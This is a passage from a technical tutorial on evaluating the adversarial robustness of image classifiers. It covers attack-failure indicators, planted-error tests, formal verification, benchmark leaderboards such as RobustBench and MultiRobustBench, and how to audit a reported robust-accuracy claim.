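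Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences whose evaluations they knew to be wrong, so these results show that the indicators can explain a known failure. It is less clear how often the indicators raise false alarms. They gave no warning for an undefended network or for one adversarially trained network. But when Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD without a limit on six more recent defences, the attack failed on some images for each defence, and they called all six evaluations unreliable.

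Other results support that verdict for one of the six, the classifier by Stutz and others that can reject inputs. The unlimited attack failed on all ten images tried, and A3's tailored attacks found far more errors on this classifier than AutoAttack did. On the other five classifiers, the unlimited attack failed on two to five of ten images. These five use forms of adversarial training, and A3 changed AutoAttack's results on such networks by less than a tenth of a point. An unlimited search can get stuck in regions that a search within 8/255 never enters, so a few such failures are a reason to look further but don't prove a large underestimate.

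### Planting an error for the attack to find

A more direct test is to check whether the attack finds an error that the tester knows exists. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) create such an error by changing only the last layer of the defended network. The procedure for each test image x is as follows.

1. Draw some random points well inside the ball around x, and others exactly at distance ε.
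2. Run all of them through the network up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for x and the inner points and the other for the points at distance ε. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Attack the new network from x with the original attack. Every point from the second group is an error within the threat model, so a good attack should find one.
5. Try about as many random points as the attack made queries, to see how easy the task was.

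The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds an error, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 95%. They tested the original evaluations of 13 published defences that stronger attacks have since broken, and 11 of those evaluations failed.

Two of the 13 defences were still unbroken when the group began. On one, by Sarkar and others, the original attack found the planted error on only 4% of images because a bug let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing the bug and increasing the steps from 20 to 75 raised that share to 100% and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60% to 1% or less.

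The other defence, by Yang and others, was a detector that rejects suspicious images. For such defences the planted errors must also get past the detector, but an attack that ignores the detector may still find them by luck. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the attack must find an error that the detector rejects. The original attack scored 26% on the ordinary test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

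The two flawed evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected a misclassification. The test could not reveal this fault because the planted network classifies every original image correctly. In the other, random points alone succeeded on more than 75% of the images, so the test was too easy to expose a weak attack.

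The tester can make the task harder by moving the new layer's decision boundary closer to the planted points. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. Because this procedure helps the attack pass, its success rate means little without the success rate of random points at the same difficulty. If random points succeed nearly as often, the test hasn't shown that the attack is strong.

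Having only two classes also limits the test. Cross-entropy can lead a search away from an error only when there are more than two classes, as in the earlier three-class example. An attack with this fault could therefore find every planted error and still miss real ones. A score of 96% also doesn't mean that the attack finds 96% of the real errors, which may be much rarer or harder to reach than the planted ones.

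### Tuning a defence against the attack that scores it

All these tests look for signs of obscurity, the gap between the true worst-case error and the error under a given attack. Any stronger attack gives a lower bound on this gap. If attack a finds an error of E(a) and attack b finds E(b), then

obscurity to a ≥ E(b) − E(a)

Uesato and colleagues used this bound on a defence that cleans each image with a neural network before classifying it. The defence kept 75% accuracy on images made to fool the classifier without the cleaning step. PGD on the whole system reduced accuracy to zero, so the obscurity to the first attack was at least 75 percentage points.

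Obscurity can grow when developers choose a defence's settings by its score under one attack. The error they measure is the true worst-case error minus the obscurity, so they can lower it by reducing the true error or by increasing the obscurity. Suppose one version of a defence has a true error of 60% and an obscurity of 5 points, and another has a true error of 70% and an obscurity of 20 points. Their measured errors are 55% and 50%, so the developers pick the second version, although its true error is higher.

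Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, varied ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, and measured robustness to two attackers who had no access to the weights. One makes adversarial images on ten other networks and hopes they transfer to the target. The other runs Square Attack with 500 queries. The table shows accuracy for a single CIFAR-10 network, with ε at 8/255 for both attacks.

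| Learning rate | No attack | Transfer attack | 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

The query attack leaves the network trained at the lowest learning rate with 13% accuracy. Someone who saw only the transfer column would choose that learning rate and report an improvement of 48 points, but at least 35 of those points are obscurity to the transfer attack. At a learning rate of 0.1 the obscurity was zero, because the transfer attack already fooled the network on every image. This fits Zimmer and Karame's explanation that lower learning rates make the loss surface less smooth, so its gradients line up less well with those of the networks on which the attacker prepares the images.

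To balance the two attacks, they searched 100 combinations of settings for high clean accuracy and a high score on whichever attack did more damage. The best single network kept 51% accuracy under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. Adversarially trained networks scored 18 and 38 points higher, respectively. The tuned figures are fair estimates for attackers limited to these two methods, but they are weak evidence about one who has the weights or can send many more queries. AutoAttack's version of Square Attack sends up to 5,000 queries.

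Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it, even if that attack is the strongest known. The same applies to an attack used for tuning. Developers who keep at least one strong, different attack for the final test can see whether the improvement carries over to it.

### Proving that no error exists

Proofs, unlike attacks, can limit the true worst-case error from above. Counting every input that nobody has proved safe as a possible error gives

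error under attack ≤ true worst-case error ≤ share of inputs without a proof

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, calculated both sides for small networks. Such a network alternates weighted sums with units called ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. If the input s to a ReLU must lie between l and u for every image in the box, there are three cases. When u is at most 0, the output y is always 0. When l is at least 0, y always equals s. Otherwise the unit is undecided, and a variable a that can only be 0 or 1 represents the two possibilities:

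y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ s − l·(1 − a)

These conditions force y to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal s when a = 1. A solver then searches the box for an image that satisfies all the conditions and gives a wrong class a higher logit than the correct one. Given enough time, it either returns such an image or proves that none exists.

The next table compares the results with PGD. "Trained for proofs" means that training also kept a provable limit on the loss low.

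| Network | ε | Error under PGD | True worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained for proofs | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| MNIST, trained for proofs | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| MNIST, trained for proofs | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| MNIST, trained for proofs | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21% to 7.21% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for proofs | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84% to 50.20% |
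| CIFAR-10, larger network, trained for proofs | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29% to 77.60% |

The solver settled every image for the first four networks, so their obscurity to PGD is known exactly. It grows from 0.3 points at ε = 0.1 to 9.8 points at ε = 0.4. The last of these networks has a clean error of 26.1%. An attacker can raise that by 22.9 points, but PGD raised it by only 13.1. PGD was most likely to miss an error when the smallest change that caused it was only just within the limit.

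For the adversarially trained network, an interval of 3.0 points remains because the solver reached its 20-minute limit on each of about 300 of the 10,000 test digits. After also accounting for which digits were sampled for the test set, the 95% interval for the true worst-case error on new digits is about 3.8% to 7.7%. The interval for the larger CIFAR-10 network is 0.3 points wide, but that network misclassifies 72.9% of unmodified images.

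Papers on training for proofs now often report both a lower and an upper bound on true robust accuracy. *LiST* (2026) develops a method for a family of networks with limited slopes, and places their true robust accuracy between the accuracy it can certify and the accuracy that remains under attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for the same seven-layer networks. The difference between the two figures is the share of images for which robustness has been neither proved nor disproved.

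### Which networks a proof can cover

How hard exact verification is depends largely on how many ReLUs are undecided, because each can double the number of cases. Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST network trained to be provably robust at ε = 0.1 had 4,804 ReLUs, of which 121 were undecided for a typical image, and the solver took 3.5 seconds. An adversarially trained network of the same size had 546 undecided ReLUs and took 136 seconds. Adding layers or increasing ε leaves more ReLUs undecided.

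Newer verifiers save time by using bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes one, α,β-CROWN, which computes a simple linear function that is never higher than the quantity it must prove positive, such as the correct logit minus a wrong one. If the linear function is positive throughout the box, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier splits the problem into smaller parts, where the bound is tighter, and tries again. A GPU can process tens of thousands of parts at once.

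The bounds can still be too loose on bigger networks. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) compared α-CROWN, an earlier method without the splitting, with PGD on three networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 limits. The gap between the two was widest for the largest network. *SDP-CROWN*'s own method narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it.

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 verification contest, whose tasks include networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The organisers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem.

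Robustness proofs now work for very large networks, if the networks are designed for them. Suppose the correct logit exceeds a wrong one by m, and the design guarantees that this difference changes by at most L per unit of change in the input. Then no input change smaller than m/L can reverse their order. Calculating m/L takes one run of the network. *LipNeXt* (2026) applies this approach to ImageNet classifiers with billions of parameters. But a tester can't add the guarantee to a finished network of another design, and a valid L calculated for an ordinary network is usually so large that m/L is tiny.

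A correct proof covers only the inputs tested and the arithmetic it assumes. Computers round numbers, so a classifier's answer may differ slightly from the one in the proof. Earlier contests allowed small violations of a task's limits, so one tool could prove a network safe while another submitted an accepted counterexample. The 2026 rules require counterexamples to obey the input limits exactly.

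*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows how serious a mismatch between the proof and the deployed network can be. It tested several verifiers on networks with planted backdoors. Two versions of α,β-CROWN detected one backdoor and missed all the others, certifying 97 of 100 images as safe. Even with a certificate, a tester should therefore attack the deployed system on the hardware and software that will run it.

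## Reporting the result and judging someone else's

A robust accuracy of 44% could be the average over three attacks, the result of the strongest one, or the share of images that withstood all three. It could also refer to changes of 2/255 or 8/255. Readers can interpret the number only if the tester reports how it was calculated and how large the changes were.

### What to report

The table shows a complete report for an invented test of a CIFAR-10 classifier.

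| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Error reported | Per-input worst-case error |
| Threat model | Attacker has the weights, wants any wrong label, and may change each colour value by up to 8/255 |
| Configurations | AutoAttack; PGD with the margin loss, Adam, 200 steps and 20 restarts; software library and version for each |
| How the tester chose them | AutoAttack fixed in advance; PGD settings from 32 trials on the test images |
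| Budget for an image that withstands everything | 5,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries, not counting the trials |
| Clean error | 12.0% (120 of 1,000) |
| Inputs counted | 1,000 random test images, with clean errors counted as errors |
| Result | At least 56.0% (560 of 1,000) |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 52.9% to 59.1% for the same attacks on new images |

The result is a lower bound, so the report gives the error as "at least 56.0%" or, equivalently, the robust accuracy as "at most 44.0%".

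The tester should also publish a file with one row per image and one column per configuration, showing which attacks succeeded. Others can then add their own attacks and recompute the per-input error without rerunning the original ones. Publishing the classifier's weights lets them check the result and try to lower it.

A test that uses less compute is still useful if the report describes the shortcuts. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* states that it used a smaller sample, ran shorter searches and omitted one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and that its accuracies are about half a point higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. Readers therefore know to compare its figures with one another and not with the leaderboard's.

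### How RobustBench does it

RobustBench lists two robust accuracies for each classifier. One comes from AutoAttack, which the organisers run. The other, the "best known" robust accuracy, is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation they have accepted. RobustBench ranks classifiers by this second figure, and anyone can submit a stronger attack to try to lower it.

AutoAttack raises a flag if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added this flag because of the k-winners-take-all model by Xiao and others. AutoAttack measured that model's robust accuracy at 18.5%, but an evaluation that included 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered it to 7.4%. The robust accuracy of another flagged model, which contains a neural differential equation, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when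 the attacker also used adversarial images made against the network that the model was based on.

RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence:

- Classifiers whose gradients are generally zero. Testing them takes gradient-free attacks, which are weaker, or a substitute gradient designed for the particular defence.
- Classifiers with random components. Averaging gradients over random draws may not be enough, and even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
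- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Computing gradients through that process is difficult or very slow.

Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often obstruct attacks without making errors much rarer, though their current guide makes an exception for those with provable guarantees. They also admit that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard. Purification defences such as DiffPure can't appear on it, so the top entry is the best only among the permitted kinds of defence.

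New entries need a public paper and a copy of the trained network, which can stay private. The organisers may temporarily list a model without the network, but they mark it as unverified.

As of April 2026, a network by Bartoldson and others led CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The runner-up was the same network with MeanSparse, a component that removes small variations in the network's internal features. The table compares three networks with and without MeanSparse.

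| Network | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with | Best known, without | Best known, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and others | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.71% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, Peng and others | 71.07% | 72.08% | 71.07% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, Wang and others | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.66% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse appears to make all three networks one to two points more robust when they are tested with AutoAttack alone. But the best known figures, which come from Auto-PGD with a substitute gradient for the new component, suggest that it makes them slightly less robust. Two of the decreases are well under a point, so MeanSparse may have no effect on those networks.

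None of these three MeanSparse entries has a warning flag. The flag depends on Square Attack finding errors that the gradient-based attacks missed, so it can't reveal errors that every attack missed. For many older entries, the flag column reads "Unknown".

Readers who quote the leaderboard should say which column they used. *VanillaBench* gives 62.12% robust accuracy for an ImageNet model with MeanSparse, while RobustBench's current list gives 58.92%. The top ImageNet model on that list has 59.68% at a limit of 4/255.

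Even the best known figure might fall further if the evaluations were combined image by image, because it is only the lowest of their separate totals. It also depends on how hard people have tried to break each model. For the CIFAR-10 leader, it equals the AutoAttack figure, which could mean either that stronger attacks failed to lower it or that nobody has submitted one.

The ranking also applies only to the chosen perturbation limit. Scionis and colleagues varied ε and found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under ℓ2 limits, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞ limits. They propose ranking models over the whole range of ε instead. They take the highest accuracy any compared model achieves at each ε, then measure how far each model's accuracy curve falls below those values overall. This avoids choosing one limit, but the score depends on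 the range and on the other models.

### Several types of change

So far, the configurations have mostly used attacks under one norm, but an attacker may be able to choose between several types of change. The permitted set is then the union of the separate sets, and a classifier is robust on an image only if no permitted change of any type causes an error.

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks to resist an attacker with three options: an ℓ∞ change of up to 0.03, an ℓ2 change of up to 0.5 or an ℓ1 change of up to 12. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so a limit on it still allows large changes to a few pixels.

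Their method, multi steepest descent, trains on images from a modified PGD attack. At each step, the attack computes one move for each of three norms and makes the one that raises the loss most. The group compared this method with two simpler ones that run PGD separately for each norm. One trains on the most harmful of the three resulting images, and the other trains on all three.

The table shows robust accuracy on the first 1,000 test images. In the "any type" column, an image is correct only if the classifier labeled it correctly under every attack of every type. The average is the mean of the three columns before it.

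| Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Average | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ changes only | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 41.3% | 15.6% |
| Most harmful of three | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 48.7% | 34.9% |
| All three | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 53.8% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 55.1% | 47.0% |

A tester who tried only ℓ∞ changes would rank the first network highest, although it is by far the weakest against an attacker who can choose the type of change. Its average accuracy is almost 26 points higher than its accuracy against such an attacker.

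For the network trained with multi steepest descent, per-input accuracy was only one percentage point below accuracy under the worst single attack type, because almost every image that withstood the ℓ∞ attacks also withstood the others. The gap was larger on MNIST, where the network trained on the most harmful of three attack results kept at least 51.0% accuracy under each type but 42.1% when the attacker could choose the type for each image.

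Later attacks found more errors on the same group's CIFAR-10 network. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports accuracies of 43.1%, 64.5% and 46.5% under the three types, and 41.4% against their union. Part of the fall from 47.0% to 41.4% may come from a slightly higher ℓ∞ limit (8/255, about 0.031) or different test images. But accuracy under ℓ1 changes fell by 6.5 points even though the ℓ1 limit was the same.

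*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) explains why earlier ℓ1 attacks were weak. An altered image must satisfy the ℓ1 limit and also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Established versions of PGD ignored the second condition when computing each step. Accounting for both conditions gave a stronger attack, which showed that earlier studies had overestimated robustness to ℓ1 changes. When a result covers a union of attack types, a weak attack on one type can make the combined robustness figure too high.

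### Average and worst-case scores in MultiRobustBench

MultiRobustBench covers a much wider range of changes. Dai and colleagues tested 16 defences for CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack, including norm-bounded changes, colour shifts and small movements of pixels. They used 20 strengths of each type and also tested unmodified images, for a total of 181 cases.

For each case P, let acc(P) be the defence's accuracy over the test images. Let ref(P) be the accuracy of a small network trained against exactly that case, averaged over three training runs. The two scores are

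average score = 100 × mean over P of [ acc(P) / ref(P) ]

worst-case score = 100 × minimum over P of [ acc(P) / ref(P) ]

The highest average score is 67.76, which means the defence keeps on average about two thirds of a specialised network's accuracy over the 181 cases. The highest worst-case score is 3.30, from a different defence. Since ref(P) can't exceed 100%, that defence's worst-case accuracy is at most 3.3%, well below the 10% expected from random guessing.

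Dividing by ref(P) adjusts for difficulty. Dai and colleagues point out that if even the best model can only guess under one attack, raw accuracy against the union will be low for every model. The ratio shows where a defence does worse than a specialised network. But an error helps an attacker just as much when a specialised network would also have made it, so neither score measures how often attacks succeed.

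The worst-case score averages over images for each case and then takes the minimum over cases, so, like the worst single-configuration error, it is not a per-input worst case. An attacker who chose the type of change for each image could do more damage. Dai and colleagues searched for the smallest successful change to each image under each type, so if they kept those results, they could calculate the per-input worst case without running new attacks.

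The worst-case score depends heavily on the strongest changes the benchmark allows. It allows ℓ∞ changes up to 0.1, about three times the 8/255 that defences usually train for, and ℓ2 changes up to 2.5, five times the usual 0.5. Suppose a defence and a network trained specifically for 8/255 both have 50% accuracy at that limit. At 0.1, the defence has 1% accuracy and a network trained for that limit has 20%. Dividing the defence's accuracy by the specialised network's gives 100% at 8/255 and 5% at 0.1, so extending the range to 0.1 cuts the worst-case score from 100 to 5 or less.

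With such strong changes, a useless classifier can score well. One that labels every image "ship" has 10% accuracy in all 181 cases because no attack can change its answer, so its worst-case score is at least 10, three times the leader's. Dai and colleagues saw a similar effect during training, when the worst-case score fell as networks began to do better than chance and became vulnerable to particular attacks.

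The top entries also differ very little. The three highest worst-case scores are 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47. If ref(P) were 50% for the first two, their accuracies would differ by 0.13 percentage points, or 13 images in 10,000, which could easily be chance.

The average score avoids these problems because it uses all the cases. It can rise even when the minimum does not. For example, when Dai and colleagues added synthetic training images, the average score of one kind of network rose while its worst-case score hardly changed. Elastic attacks, which distort an image smoothly, largely determined the worst-case score.

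But the average assumes that attackers use all 181 cases equally often, and it can hide a complete failure against one type. An average is better suited to natural disturbances such as fog or blur, and RobustBench uses one in its separate leaderboards for them.

Ranking by average accuracy and ranking by accuracy against the union of attacks can disagree even when the limits are moderate. *Quick Fine-Tuning* compared two training methods on a large CIFAR-10 network, using the three norms from Maini and colleagues' test. Stochastic adversarial training, which picks the type of attack at random during training, had higher average accuracy (56.2% vs. 54.6%), but training on the most harmful of the three attacks had higher accuracy against their union (47.4% vs. 45.7%).

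For a security test, the threat model should determine which attack types and strengths to include. The tester can then rank defences by per-input error over that set and also list the result for each attack type, so that one difficult type doesn't hide the results for the others.

### Auditing a typical claim

Suppose a paper presents an image classifier with 85% clean accuracy. Its accuracy falls to 62%, 58% and 55% under three attacks run at their default settings, and the abstract reports the average as "58% robust accuracy". A reviewer wants to know which claims these numbers support.

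If the attacks used the same images and threat model, and every clean error counts as an error under attack, the total errors are 38%, 42% and 45%. Each total includes the same 15% of images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, so the attacks caused errors on a further 23%, 27% and 30% of the images.

If the strongest attack broke every image that the others broke, the per-input error is 45%. If no two attacks broke the same image, it is 15 + 23 + 27 + 30 = 95%. The share of images that withstood all three attacks is therefore between 5% and 55%.

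The reviewer can conclude only that the true robust accuracy on these images is at most 55%. It could be lower, even zero, because all three attacks may have missed errors. The 58% in the abstract is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks one of the three attacks at random.

The reviewer should ask for more information, starting with whatever could lower the 55% most.

| What to ask for | How far the 55% could change |
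|---|---|
| The full threat model, and whether the attacks covered every part of the defence | To zero |
| The attack settings, and a new run with tuned settings and restarts | To zero |
| A record of which attack broke which image | To 5% |
| How the test treated clean errors and which images it counted | To 40% |
| The number of images and how the authors selected them | About 3 points either way with 1,000 random images, or 10 with 100 |

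The limits in the first two rows are realistic, since the repaired attacks of Pintor and colleagues reduced the accuracy of several published defences almost to zero. In Mosbach and colleagues' tests, tuning the attack lowered accuracy much less for adversarially trained networks than for those with logit squeezing. An unusual defence that nobody has attacked with a tailored method therefore deserves more suspicion than ordinary adversarial training.

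The record of successes will rarely change the figure by close to 50 points. The gap never exceeded about 2.2 points in AutoAttack's main results, though three attacks at default settings may overlap less and so leave a larger gap. If the authors saved their results, the record takes no further computation, so the reviewer can request it even if there is no time to run new attacks.

The 40% in the fourth row applies if the authors scored only the altered images and the strongest attack happened to correct all the classifier's original mistakes. Counting those images as errors would take 15 points off the 55%. If the authors instead attacked only images that the classifier originally got right and reported the share it still classified correctly, the robust accuracy over all images would be 0.85 × 55%, or about 47%.

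Suppose the authors reply with records showing that 48% of the test images withstood all three attacks. The reviewer then runs PGD with tuned settings and 20 restarts on those images and breaks another 17% of the full test set. The claim should now read "at most 31% robust accuracy", followed by the threat model and the four configurations.

Until then, the reviewer can't say whether the new classifier is more robust than a rival with 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, because both the 55% and the 50% are upper limits on robust accuracy, and the 55% comes from a weaker test. A different rival with a proven robust accuracy of 60% on the same images and under the same threat model would be more robust than the new classifier, whose robust accuracy can't exceed 55%.
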